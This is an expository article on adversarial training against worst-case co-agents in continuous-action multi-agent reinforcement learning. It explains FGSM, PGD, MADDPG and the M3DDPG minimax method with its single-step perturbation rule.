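# Adversarial training against worst-case co-agents in continuous-action multi-agent reinforcement learning

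## What are adversarial examples, and how do agents with continuous actions learn together?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, each a program that picks actions and collects rewards, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tends to depend on the habits of the agents it trained with. Adversarial training against worst-case co-agents is one way to try to reduce that dependence. An agent's co-agents are all the others in the environment, whether teammates or opponents. During training, the learner is updated as if its co-agents had changed their actions, within some limit, in whatever way hurts it most, and it has to do well anyway. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed M3DDPG, the best-known method of this kind.

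Adversarial training against worst-case co-agents draws on research on image classifiers, where small deliberate changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. It uses algorithms developed for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or steering angles.

### Why many tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows a photograph of a panda that an object-recognition network classified as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see, about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

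Earlier explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that the networks behave too much like linear functions. Their argument starts with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write $x$ for the input, $w$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the change. The score of the changed input is

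$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

Suppose the adversary may move each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, it increases inputs with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the weights have average size $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

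A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. If, for illustration, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and the weights have size $m = 0.01$, each input shifts the score by only 0.00007, but together they shift it by about 10.5. Nearly all of this shift comes from choosing the perturbation's direction. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.03, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

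### The fast gradient sign step

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. For a small change $\eta$,

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

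The adversary wants to make $\eta^\top g$ as large as it can while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below $\varepsilon$. This is a maximum-norm bound, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius, the largest distance by which the adversary may move anything from its original value. The sum $\eta^\top g$ splits into separate terms $\eta_i g_i$, and each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The best perturbation of the linearised loss is therefore

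$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign step. It requires one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to compute gradients for the weights. The sign appears only because the bound limits each component of $\eta$ separately. If the bound limited the Euclidean length of $\eta$ instead, the same reasoning would give $\varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$.

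For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the step finds the true worst case, since the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. For deep networks the step only approximates the worst case, but one network still misclassified 89.4% of perturbed images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

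### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training feeds such inputs back to the learner. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mixture of the loss on the clean input and the loss after the perturbation:

$$\tfrac12 J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

The procedure computes fresh perturbations as the network changes, so the examples always target its current weaknesses. In a larger version of the digit network, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on clean digits improved slightly. Control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% error rate doesn't show how the network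 would fare against a better search for perturbations.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the general problem that this recipe approximates. With $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of data and $\mathcal S$ for the set of permitted perturbations, the task is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

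The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation that does the most damage to a given network, and the outer minimisation is the training. A small inner value means that no permitted perturbation does much harm, which is a far stronger guarantee than resistance to one particular attack. However, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method approximates the solution in one step.

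Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the result to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Under a maximum-norm bound, the projection clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas a single-step method uses only the gradient at the starting point.

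To see how close PGD gets to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist. Their evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, and they did not prove the conjecture.

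To train, they found a damaging $\delta$ with PGD and then updated the network on the perturbed input as usual. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the search for $\delta$ is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while ordinary training of the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean photographs. Stronger defences have followed these 2017 results, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

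### Markov games and continuous actions

Unlike a classifier, which answers once, an agent acts repeatedly, and its actions change what it and the other agents face next. The usual model is a Markov game. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$. Each of the $N$ agents receives an observation $o_i$, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action $a_i$. The state and all agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_i$. Agents whose rewards coincide form a team, those whose rewards conflict are opponents, and many games contain both.

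A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be random, giving a probability for each action, or deterministic, in which case $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$. Each agent tries to maximise its expected return,

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the game and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away is worth about 36% of the same reward now.

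Many algorithms learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The network that estimates this function is called the critic. It is trained so that its estimate for an action matches the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The simplest way to act on a good critic is to choose the action with the highest $Q$.

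The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games, has one output unit for each possible action and finds the best action by picking the largest output. This works when there are few actions, but a continuous control problem would need infinitely many units (*Reward Machines*, 2020). The range of each action could be divided into a few settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints. Three settings per joint make $3^7 = 2187$ actions, and eleven settings make over 19 million. Three such arms working side by side have more than 10 billion combined actions, even with only three settings per joint.

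*Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) partly avoids this problem by giving each dimension of the action its own separate set of probabilities, so the seven-joint arm needs 21 outputs instead of 2187. This keeps the policy small enough to sample from and train. It doesn't by itself find the best or worst combination under a critic that scores all the joints together, which a worst-case search needs to do.

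### Following the critic's slope

The deterministic policy gradient avoids the search. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proposed moving the policy a little way in the direction in which $Q$ rises, in place of a global maximisation at every step. For a policy $\mu_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and expected return $J(\theta)$, they proved that

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

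The second factor shows which way to change the action to increase its value, and the first shows how to change the parameters so that the policy's action moves that way. For example, if the policy steers at 10 degrees in some state and the critic's slope there is positive, the update shifts the policy towards a slightly larger angle in that state, without comparing all possible angles. The theorem shows that the gradient needs no extra term, even though changing the policy also changes which states it visits.

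The policy update closely resembles the fast gradient sign step. Both differentiate a trained network with respect to its input and use the gradient to change that input slightly. The fast gradient sign step changes pixels to raise a classifier's loss, while the policy update changes the agent's own action to raise its value.

Lillicrap and colleagues turned the theorem into a practical algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses neural networks for both the policy (the actor) and the critic. A replay buffer and target networks keep training stable. The buffer stores past experience and supplies random batches of it for training. The target networks are slowly changing copies of the actor and critic that supply the values the critic learns to match. The agent explores by adding noise to its actions. DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, but its critic estimated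 values less accurately on the harder ones, even where it trained a good policy.

### MADDPG: one critic that sees everyone

DDPG works poorly when it is run separately for each agent in a Markov game. As the other agents change their policies, the same action in the same state leads to different results, so old experience in the buffer becomes misleading. The learning signal is also noisy. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) analyses a toy game in which each agent makes a yes-or-no choice and earns a reward only if all the agents agree. If an agent estimates its gradient from a single sample and ignores the others' actions, the probability that it moves in the right direction halves with every agent added.

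Their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), gives each agent a centralised critic, $Q_i(\mathbf x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Its inputs are the actions of all agents and some information $\mathbf x$ about the state, in the simplest case everybody's observations. Once the actions are known, the policies behind them make no difference to what happens next, so from the critic's side the environment holds still. Each critic minimises

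$$\mathcal L_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i(\mathbf x, a_1,\dots,a_N) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf x', a_1',\dots,a_N')\Big|_{a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j')},$$

where a prime on $\mathbf x$, $o$ or $a$ marks the next time step and a prime on $Q$ or $\mu$ marks a target network. The actor update is the deterministic policy gradient with the larger critic in place of the old one:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf x, a_1,\dots,a_i,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

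The actor update takes co-agents' actions from the replay buffer, which records what they actually did, while the target $y$ takes them from the co-agents' target policies. Both sets of actions are nominal, meaning that no adversary has altered them.

The critics are used only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observation alone. Training requires access to the other agents' policies, which is easy in a simulation. Where access is difficult, an agent can learn to approximate those policies from observed behaviour, and on one communication task this worked as well as using the real ones. Another limitation is that the critic's input grows with the number of agents.

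Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world. In one task, a speaker sees which landmark is the target and must guide a listener to it. Listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG. In a chase game, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 10.3 when the algorithms were swapped.

### Agents that fit their partners

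A centralised critic makes learning more stable, but it does not widen the range of behaviour an agent learns to handle. Both updates take co-agents' actions from their current or earlier policies, and the gradient improves the learner's response to those actions. Other behaviour enters only through exploration noise. For example, two robots that have always passed each other on the right can learn to do so perfectly and still collide with a new robot that keeps left.

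Lowe and colleagues recognised the problem, especially in competitive games, where an agent can become strong by overfitting to its rivals and then fail when they change strategy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports the same overfitting in agents that learn independently and introduces joint-policy correlation to measure it. Li and colleagues write that the resulting policy may be only locally optimal, performing well against the training partners' current policies but possibly much worse against others.

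The remedy in the MADDPG paper was to train two or three sub-policies for each agent and use a randomly chosen one in each episode, which exposed each agent to a wider range of partners. These agents were stronger than agents with a single policy. But the procedure does not push the sub-policies towards behaviour that would expose a weakness, and random variation did little to help the digit classifiers. M3DDPG searches for such behaviour directly. Co-agents' actions are continuous inputs to the learner's critic, so one backward pass gives the direction in which a small change to those actions lowers the learner's value fastest.

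## What changes when the thing perturbed is another agent's action?

Searching a critic's inputs for harmful co-agent actions is much like searching a classifier's pixels for harmful changes. Li and colleagues draw this parallel themselves and set the classifier's adversarial objective beside their own. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of every agent except agent $i$. The two problems then line up like this:

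| | Image classifier | Agent $i$ in a Markov game |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | pixels $x$ | co-agents' actions $a_{-i}$ |
| What the adversary tries to raise | loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ | negative value $-Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i})$ |
| What training adjusts | classifier weights $\theta$ | policy weights $\theta_i$ |
| Where the examples come from | a fixed set of images | a replay buffer that keeps changing |
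| The right answer | a label $y$ | none |

Substituting the right-hand column into the min-max problem for classifiers, and flipping the signs because the learner wants high value instead of low loss, gives

$$\max_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}} Q_i\big(\mathbf x,\, \mu_i(o_i),\, a_{-i}\big)\Big].$$

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already used the critic to attack a single DDPG agent, perturbing the agent's observations in the direction that lowers the critic's value. Li and colleagues also used the critic, but perturbed the other agents' actions instead.

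Perturbing another agent's action instead of an image changes how the learner can defend itself. An image classifier receives the perturbed pixels as input and can learn to process them differently. When co-agents' actions are perturbed, only the critic receives them. The policy still receives its ordinary observation, so it has to choose an action that will turn out well even if the co-agents deviate at the same moment.

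### The minimax objective

An agent's return depends on a whole episode, so the minimum has to cover every time step. Li and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

$$J_M(\theta_i) = \min_{a_{-i}^0,\, a_{-i}^1,\, \dots}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_i(s^t, a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\Big], \qquad a_i^t = \mu_i(o_i^t).$$

They keep the traditional name "minimax", although with rewards in place of losses this is a max-min problem.

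Searching over whole sequences of actions would be hopeless, but the sum has a structure that helps. Split off the first reward. Everything after it depends on the past only through the next state $s'$, so the co-agents' later choices can wait until $s'$ is known. The minimum over those choices then moves inside the expectation over $s'$, and the same argument applies again at the following step. The result is a recursion for a modified Q-function:

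$$Q_{M,i}(s, a_i, a_{-i}) = r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}'} Q_{M,i}\big(s', \mu_i(o_i'), a_{-i}'\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a joint action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose value is 10 if the co-agents behave normally from then on, but only 4 if they take the worst-case actions. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an ordinary critic should learn the value $1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 10.5$ for the joint action, and the minimax critic should learn $1 + 0.95 \times 4 = 4.8$.

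Moving the minimum inside the expectation, as the recursion does, lets the co-agent choose its action after seeing the current state. For example, if a coin toss places the learner at one of two doors and a co-agent can block one of them, a co-agent that must choose before the toss stops the learner half the time, while one that chooses afterwards stops it every time. The original objective agrees with the recursion only if each $a_{-i}^t$ can depend on the state at time $t$.

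Multiplying both sides of the recursion by $-1$ turns the minimum into a maximum and the reward into $-r_i$, which gives the ordinary equation for an optimal Q-function. Once the learner's policy is fixed, its co-agents therefore collectively face a single-agent problem with reward $-r_i$. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) uses the same construction, which it calls a worst-case Markov decision process, to measure how badly the other agents could hurt a given one. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, use it to prove that a best adversary exists against any fixed policy when states and actions are finite, though their adversaries alter observations rather than actions.

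The construction also puts all the co-agents under one controller, so three rivals who would normally fight each other instead coordinate perfectly against the learner.

To learn $Q_{M,i}$, Li and colleagues insert the minimum into both MADDPG updates. The critic's target becomes

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a_{-i}'} Q_{M,i}'\big(\mathbf x', \mu_i'(o_i'), a_{-i}'\big),$$

and the actor follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_M = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}^\star)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big], \qquad a_{-i}^\star = \arg\min_{a_{-i}} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

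The critic's loss uses the actions stored in the buffer for the current step, since the recorded reward resulted from those actions. It takes the minimum over the other agents' actions only at the next step.

Li and colleagues' formula for the actor update is correct under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, which allows the gradient calculation to treat the worst reply as fixed. They justify the update by saying that the adversarial actions do not depend on $\theta_i$, which is not quite right, because the worst reply usually changes when the learner's own action changes.

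The minimum over the co-agents' actions cannot be computed with a critic that takes only the learner's own observation and action, because such a critic averages over whatever the co-agents happened to do and cannot evaluate alternatives. The centralised critic of Lowe and colleagues, introduced to stabilise learning, has the required inputs. The exact minimax version also removes one source of instability, since $Q_{M,i}$ depends on the rules of the game and the learner's policy but not on the co-agents' current policies. This benefit is lost when the search is restricted to actions close to the co-agents' current ones.

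Each learner also needs a separate value for the perturbation to minimise. *SAJA* (2025) still uses M3DDPG as a defence to test attacks against, but adapts it to one shared critic with a separate output for each agent. The adapted critic update applies a single perturbation to the joint action instead of a separate one for each learner. When lowering one agent's value raises another's, no single perturbation can be the worst for both.

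### Where the analogy strains

A classifier's loss can be computed exactly from the network, the perturbed image and the correct label, but the critic's value is a trained network's estimate. That estimate can be wrong, especially for combinations of actions that rarely occur in the buffer. A search for the worst action may therefore find a real weakness in the policy or just an action whose value the critic underestimates.

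Minimising makes such errors worse. Suppose every action open to a co-agent is worth 5 to the learner, but the critic's estimates range from 4 to 6. The minimum is then near 4. This shortfall carries over into the next target, where minimising adds to it again. If each minimum lowers the estimate by a further 1, the total shortfall $B$ settles where $B = \gamma(B+1)$, which gives $B = 19$ for $\gamma = 0.95$. The shortfall may be smaller in practice, because real errors may be less persistent and a search over a small region covers fewer of them. But an adversarially trained classifier has no comparable feedback loop, because its loss formula stays the same however the attack works.

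Harm also builds up over an episode, unlike harm from perturbing separate images. If a co-agent can drift a further 0.1 units from its usual path at every step, it can end a 25-step episode 2.5 units away. Even a tight limit on each action can therefore allow a large deviation over the episode.

The training data also change, because the agents that fill the replay buffer keep changing. M3DDPG uses perturbed actions only to compute updates. The agents collect data by playing their normal actions plus exploration noise, so the buffer contains few of the situations that a sustained attack would produce, and the critic has to extrapolate to them.

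The deepest difference is probably that perturbing a co-agent's action can change the correct response. Adversarial training for images works because a tiny change to a picture of a panda leaves it a picture of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues describe their procedure as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. But if an oncoming robot veers slightly left, the best response may be to steer differently, and for a large enough change it almost certainly is. The agent therefore learns to choose actions whose value holds up under perturbation, rather than to give the same answer each time, as a classifier does.

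This also removes the usual basis for choosing a perturbation radius. For images, the radius can be the largest change that people fail to notice, but for actions someone has to decide which deviations are plausible. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si et al., 2023) discusses the same choice for agents facing uncertain environments, where a weak adversary misses changes that matter and one that is too strong makes the agent prepare for unrealistic situations.

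Besides limiting an adversary by distance, a method can also require its behavior to be optimal in some setting. The worst-case process in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* limits every agent to actions that would be optimal if that agent were alone. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) require each agent's policy to be the best response to some possible partner. They found that without such a rule, adversarial objectives in cooperative games drive agents to sabotage their own task.

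### Three meanings of "worst case"

Because an adversary can have more or less freedom and more or less knowledge, "worst case" can mean quite different things in this literature.

The local worst case is the lowest value that co-agents can cause while each stays within the perturbation radius of its nominal action. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) writes M3DDPG's objective this way, taking the minimum over a bounded set. Li and colleagues' own minimax equations have no such bound, so they describe the full-range worst case, in which co-agents may take any permitted action at every step. Only their practical algorithm limits the perturbation, by taking one small gradient step away from the nominal actions, which makes the training much less pessimistic than the stated objective.

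The remaining meaning of "worst case" is the lowest return an adversary can cause when it plans over the episode but acts only on what it can observe. A tester estimates this by freezing the finished policy and training an opponent against it. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) does this with an adversary that applies external forces, training it five times for two million steps each. Since training may not find the best attack, the lowest return found this way can be higher than the true minimum.

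Some of these values have a fixed order. Let $V_{\text{full}}$, $V_\varepsilon$ and $V_{\text{obs}}$ be the exact values of one fixed policy under the full-range, local and observation-limited worst cases, and let $V_{\text{nom}}$ be its value when co-agents behave normally. Then

$$V_{\text{full}} \le V_\varepsilon \le V_{\text{nom}}, \qquad V_{\text{full}} \le V_{\text{obs}} \le V_{\text{nom}}.$$

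An adversary with the full action range and full knowledge always does at least as much damage as one restricted in either respect. $V_\varepsilon$ and $V_{\text{obs}}$ have no fixed order, because the local adversary has more information but the observation-limited one has a wider range of actions. Good results against small perturbations therefore don't guarantee good results against a trained opponent, or vice versa.

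This knowledge matters a great deal in physical deception, one of Li and colleagues' test environments. Two cooperating agents try to get one of them to a target landmark while keeping an adversary away from it. There are two landmarks, and the adversary can't observe which is the target, so the agents learn to cover both. However, the critic's information $\mathbf x$ includes the cooperating agents' observations, which identify the target. An adversary that minimises the exact $Q_{M,i}$ can therefore head straight for the right landmark. Deception doesn't work against it, so an agent that solved the written objective perfectly would have no reason to try it.

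The practical algorithm reduces this problem, because a small step changes the adversary's movement only a little, but doesn't remove it. The gradient comes from a critic that has the hidden information, so even a small perturbation can point towards the target.

Real co-agents often have stable habits, which a learner that remembers earlier steps could also discover and exploit. Wang and colleagues examined when a max-min problem obeys a recursion of this general type. For a learner restricted to deterministic choices, they found cases where the recursion fails if the learner can use the history of play but the adversary cannot. In those cases, the learner can experiment to find out which adversary it faces. The recursion doesn't account for this because its adversary chooses afresh in every state.

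### Why a fixed action guarantees less than a random one

M3DDPG trains deterministic policies, and this limits what it can guarantee, however good the search for the worst case. A game with a single move is enough to show it. The learner picks $a_1$ and a co-agent picks $a_2$, both between $-1$ and $1$, and the learner receives

$$r = (a_1 - a_2)^2 .$$

The learner wants the two numbers to be far apart. Any fixed choice of $a_1$ guarantees only 0, because the co-agent can choose the same number. Now let the learner choose $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. Its expected reward is

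$$\tfrac12(-1-a_2)^2 + \tfrac12(1-a_2)^2 = 1 + a_2^2 ,$$

which is at least 1 whatever the co-agent does. No strategy guarantees more, since a co-agent that plays 0 holds the reward to $a_1^2$, and that never exceeds 1. Randomising therefore raises the guarantee from 0 to 1.

The example also shows how much the worst cases can differ. Suppose the co-agent normally plays 0 and the learner always plays 1, so the normal reward is 1. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, the local worst case is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and the full-range worst case is 0. A trained opponent would also reduce the reward to 0 without seeing the learner's move in advance, because it can learn that the learner always plays 1.

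Shah and Parrilo (2008), in *Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization*, analyse a "guessing game" with the same payoff but with numbers between 0 and 1, where the best guarantee is a quarter as large. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) gives the general result that, for actions between $-1$ and $1$, every two-player zero-sum game whose payoff is a polynomial in the two actions has a pair of optimal mixed strategies.

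When actions also affect future states, the optimal probabilities change. Shah and Parrilo add a second state in which the payoff is reversed, and let the learner's action determine the chance of staying in the state that favours it. Playing 1 in that state guarantees staying, so the learner's best strategy there is to play 1 with probability 0.614 instead of one half. This makes the learner slightly more predictable but more likely to stay. They also prove that a recursion based on random strategies has a unique solution for such games, even though each player has infinitely many actions.

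The same idea goes back to the beginnings of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging each policy by its results against the opponent that makes it look worst. For two players with opposed interests, he defined the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{o}\; \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s, a, o),$$

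where $\pi$ gives the probability of each of the learner's actions $a$, and $o$ is the opponent's action. The opponent may know the probabilities, but not which action comes up. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, the formula reduces to $\max_a \min_o Q(s,a,o)$ and a deterministic policy is good enough. Li and colleagues' objective has this second form. It treats agents that move simultaneously as if the learner always had to move first and show its hand.

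Littman measured how much this can hurt a player in a simplified game of football on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained some players with ordinary Q-learning, which produces deterministic policies, and others with minimax-Q, which uses the formula above and can randomise. He then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers. The Q-learning players won none, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Yet one of them had won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent, more than any other player.

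A deterministic policy can still be unpredictable if it depends on something the opponent cannot see. If the learner in the one-move game has a private coin and plays 1 on heads and $-1$ on tails, its policy is deterministic, but a co-agent that cannot see the coin faces the same even mixture as before. The learner's guarantee is again 1. In the minimax recursion the coin is part of the state, so the adversary sees it and the guarantee falls back to 0. Li and colleagues' covert communication task relies on this kind of secret. Alice encodes a message to Bob with a random key that Eve, an eavesdropper, does not have. The key protects the message against the real Eve, but the full-range objective gives the key no value.

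## How does M3DDPG compute its perturbations?

Both of Li and colleagues' minimax updates contain a minimum over the co-agents' actions, which must be recomputed for every agent and every sampled transition. This minimum has no closed-form solution because the critic is a non-linear network and the actions are continuous. An inner loop of gradient descent could search for it, but Li and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation to run in every update. They instead use Multi-Agent Adversarial Learning (MAAL), which treats the critic as linear near the current actions and takes a single gradient step. M3DDPG is MADDPG with the minimax updates, solved approximately by MAAL.

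### From a minimum to a single step

Write each co-agent's worst action as its nominal action plus a perturbation, $a_j + \delta_j$. If the perturbations are small, the critic's value changes almost linearly:

$$Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) \approx Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}) + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_j^\top g_j, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

Each co-agent has its own term in the sum, and that term falls fastest when $a_j$ moves directly against $g_j$. One backward pass through the critic gives every $g_j$. However, all these gradients are evaluated at the same starting point, so each perturbation is computed without accounting for the others. If two opponents can trap the learner only by closing in together, the linear approximation omits that joint effect.

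A linear function has no lowest point, so the approximation gives a direction but not a distance. In the basic version of MAAL, the distance is proportional to the gradient:

$$\delta_j = -\alpha\, g_j .$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the step size, which someone has to choose before training. Each co-agent can have its own, written $\alpha_j$.

### The critic target and the actor update

M3DDPG uses this step twice. In the critic's target, it replaces the minimum over the co-agents' next actions:

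$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{M,i}'\big(\mathbf x',\, a_i',\, a_{-i}' + \delta_{-i}'\big), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k'), \qquad \delta_j' = -\alpha_j \nabla_{a_j'} Q_{M,i}'(\mathbf x', a_1', \dots, a_N').$$

In the actor update, it replaces the minimum over their current actions:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf x, a \sim \text{buffer}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_{M,i}\big(\mathbf x,\, a_i,\, a_{-i} + \delta_{-i}\big)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big], \qquad \delta_j = -\alpha_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

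The M3DDPG paper's final formula for $\delta_j'$ has the current state $\mathbf x$ where the preceding derivation has the next state $\mathbf x'$. The next state must be the intended one, because the perturbed actions are the ones taken in that state.

The full algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Every agent acts, using its current policy plus exploration noise.
2. The environment returns the rewards and the new state, and the replay buffer stores the transition $(\mathbf x, a, r, \mathbf x')$.
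3. For agent $i$, the algorithm draws a random batch of $S$ stored transitions.
4. For each transition, it asks the target policies for everyone's next action, moves the co-agents' actions against the gradient of agent $i$'s target critic, and computes $y$.
5. It adjusts the critic to reduce the average of $(y - Q_{M,i}(\mathbf x, a))^2$, using the recorded actions without any perturbation.
6. It moves the co-agents' recorded actions against the critic's gradient, puts the current policy's action in place of agent $i$'s recorded one, and updates the policy.
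7. Once steps 3 to 6 are complete for every agent, each target network moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the network it copies.

M3DDPG differs from the original MADDPG algorithm, as reprinted in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), only in steps 4 and 6. In these updates, the critic's target and the policy's gradient use only the co-agents' perturbed actions, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight.

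As in MADDPG, the critic target takes the co-agents' nominal actions from their target policies, while the actor update takes them from the replay buffer. The critic target uses the target policies because a stored transition contains the next state but not the next actions.

The difference matters more once there is an adversary. Suppose a robot used to pass on the right and has since learned to pass on the left. For an old transition, the actor update prepares the learner for small deviations from passing on the right, which might not include anything the robot would do now. The critic target prepares it for small deviations from passing on the left. But old transitions also expose the policy to a wider range of behaviour than a small perturbation could. Some of an M3DDPG agent's robustness may therefore come from training on old data, although this applies equally to MADDPG.

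### How far to move

Li and colleagues describe three ways to set the length of the step. All three move the action in the same direction.

| Rule | Perturbation $\delta_j$ | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $-\alpha_j\, g_j$ | $\alpha_j \lVert g_j \rVert$ |
| Fixed length | $-\alpha_j\, g_j / \lVert g_j \rVert$ | $\alpha_j$ |
| Proportional | $-\alpha_j \lVert a_j \rVert\, g_j / \lVert g_j \rVert$ | $\alpha_j \lVert a_j \rVert$ |

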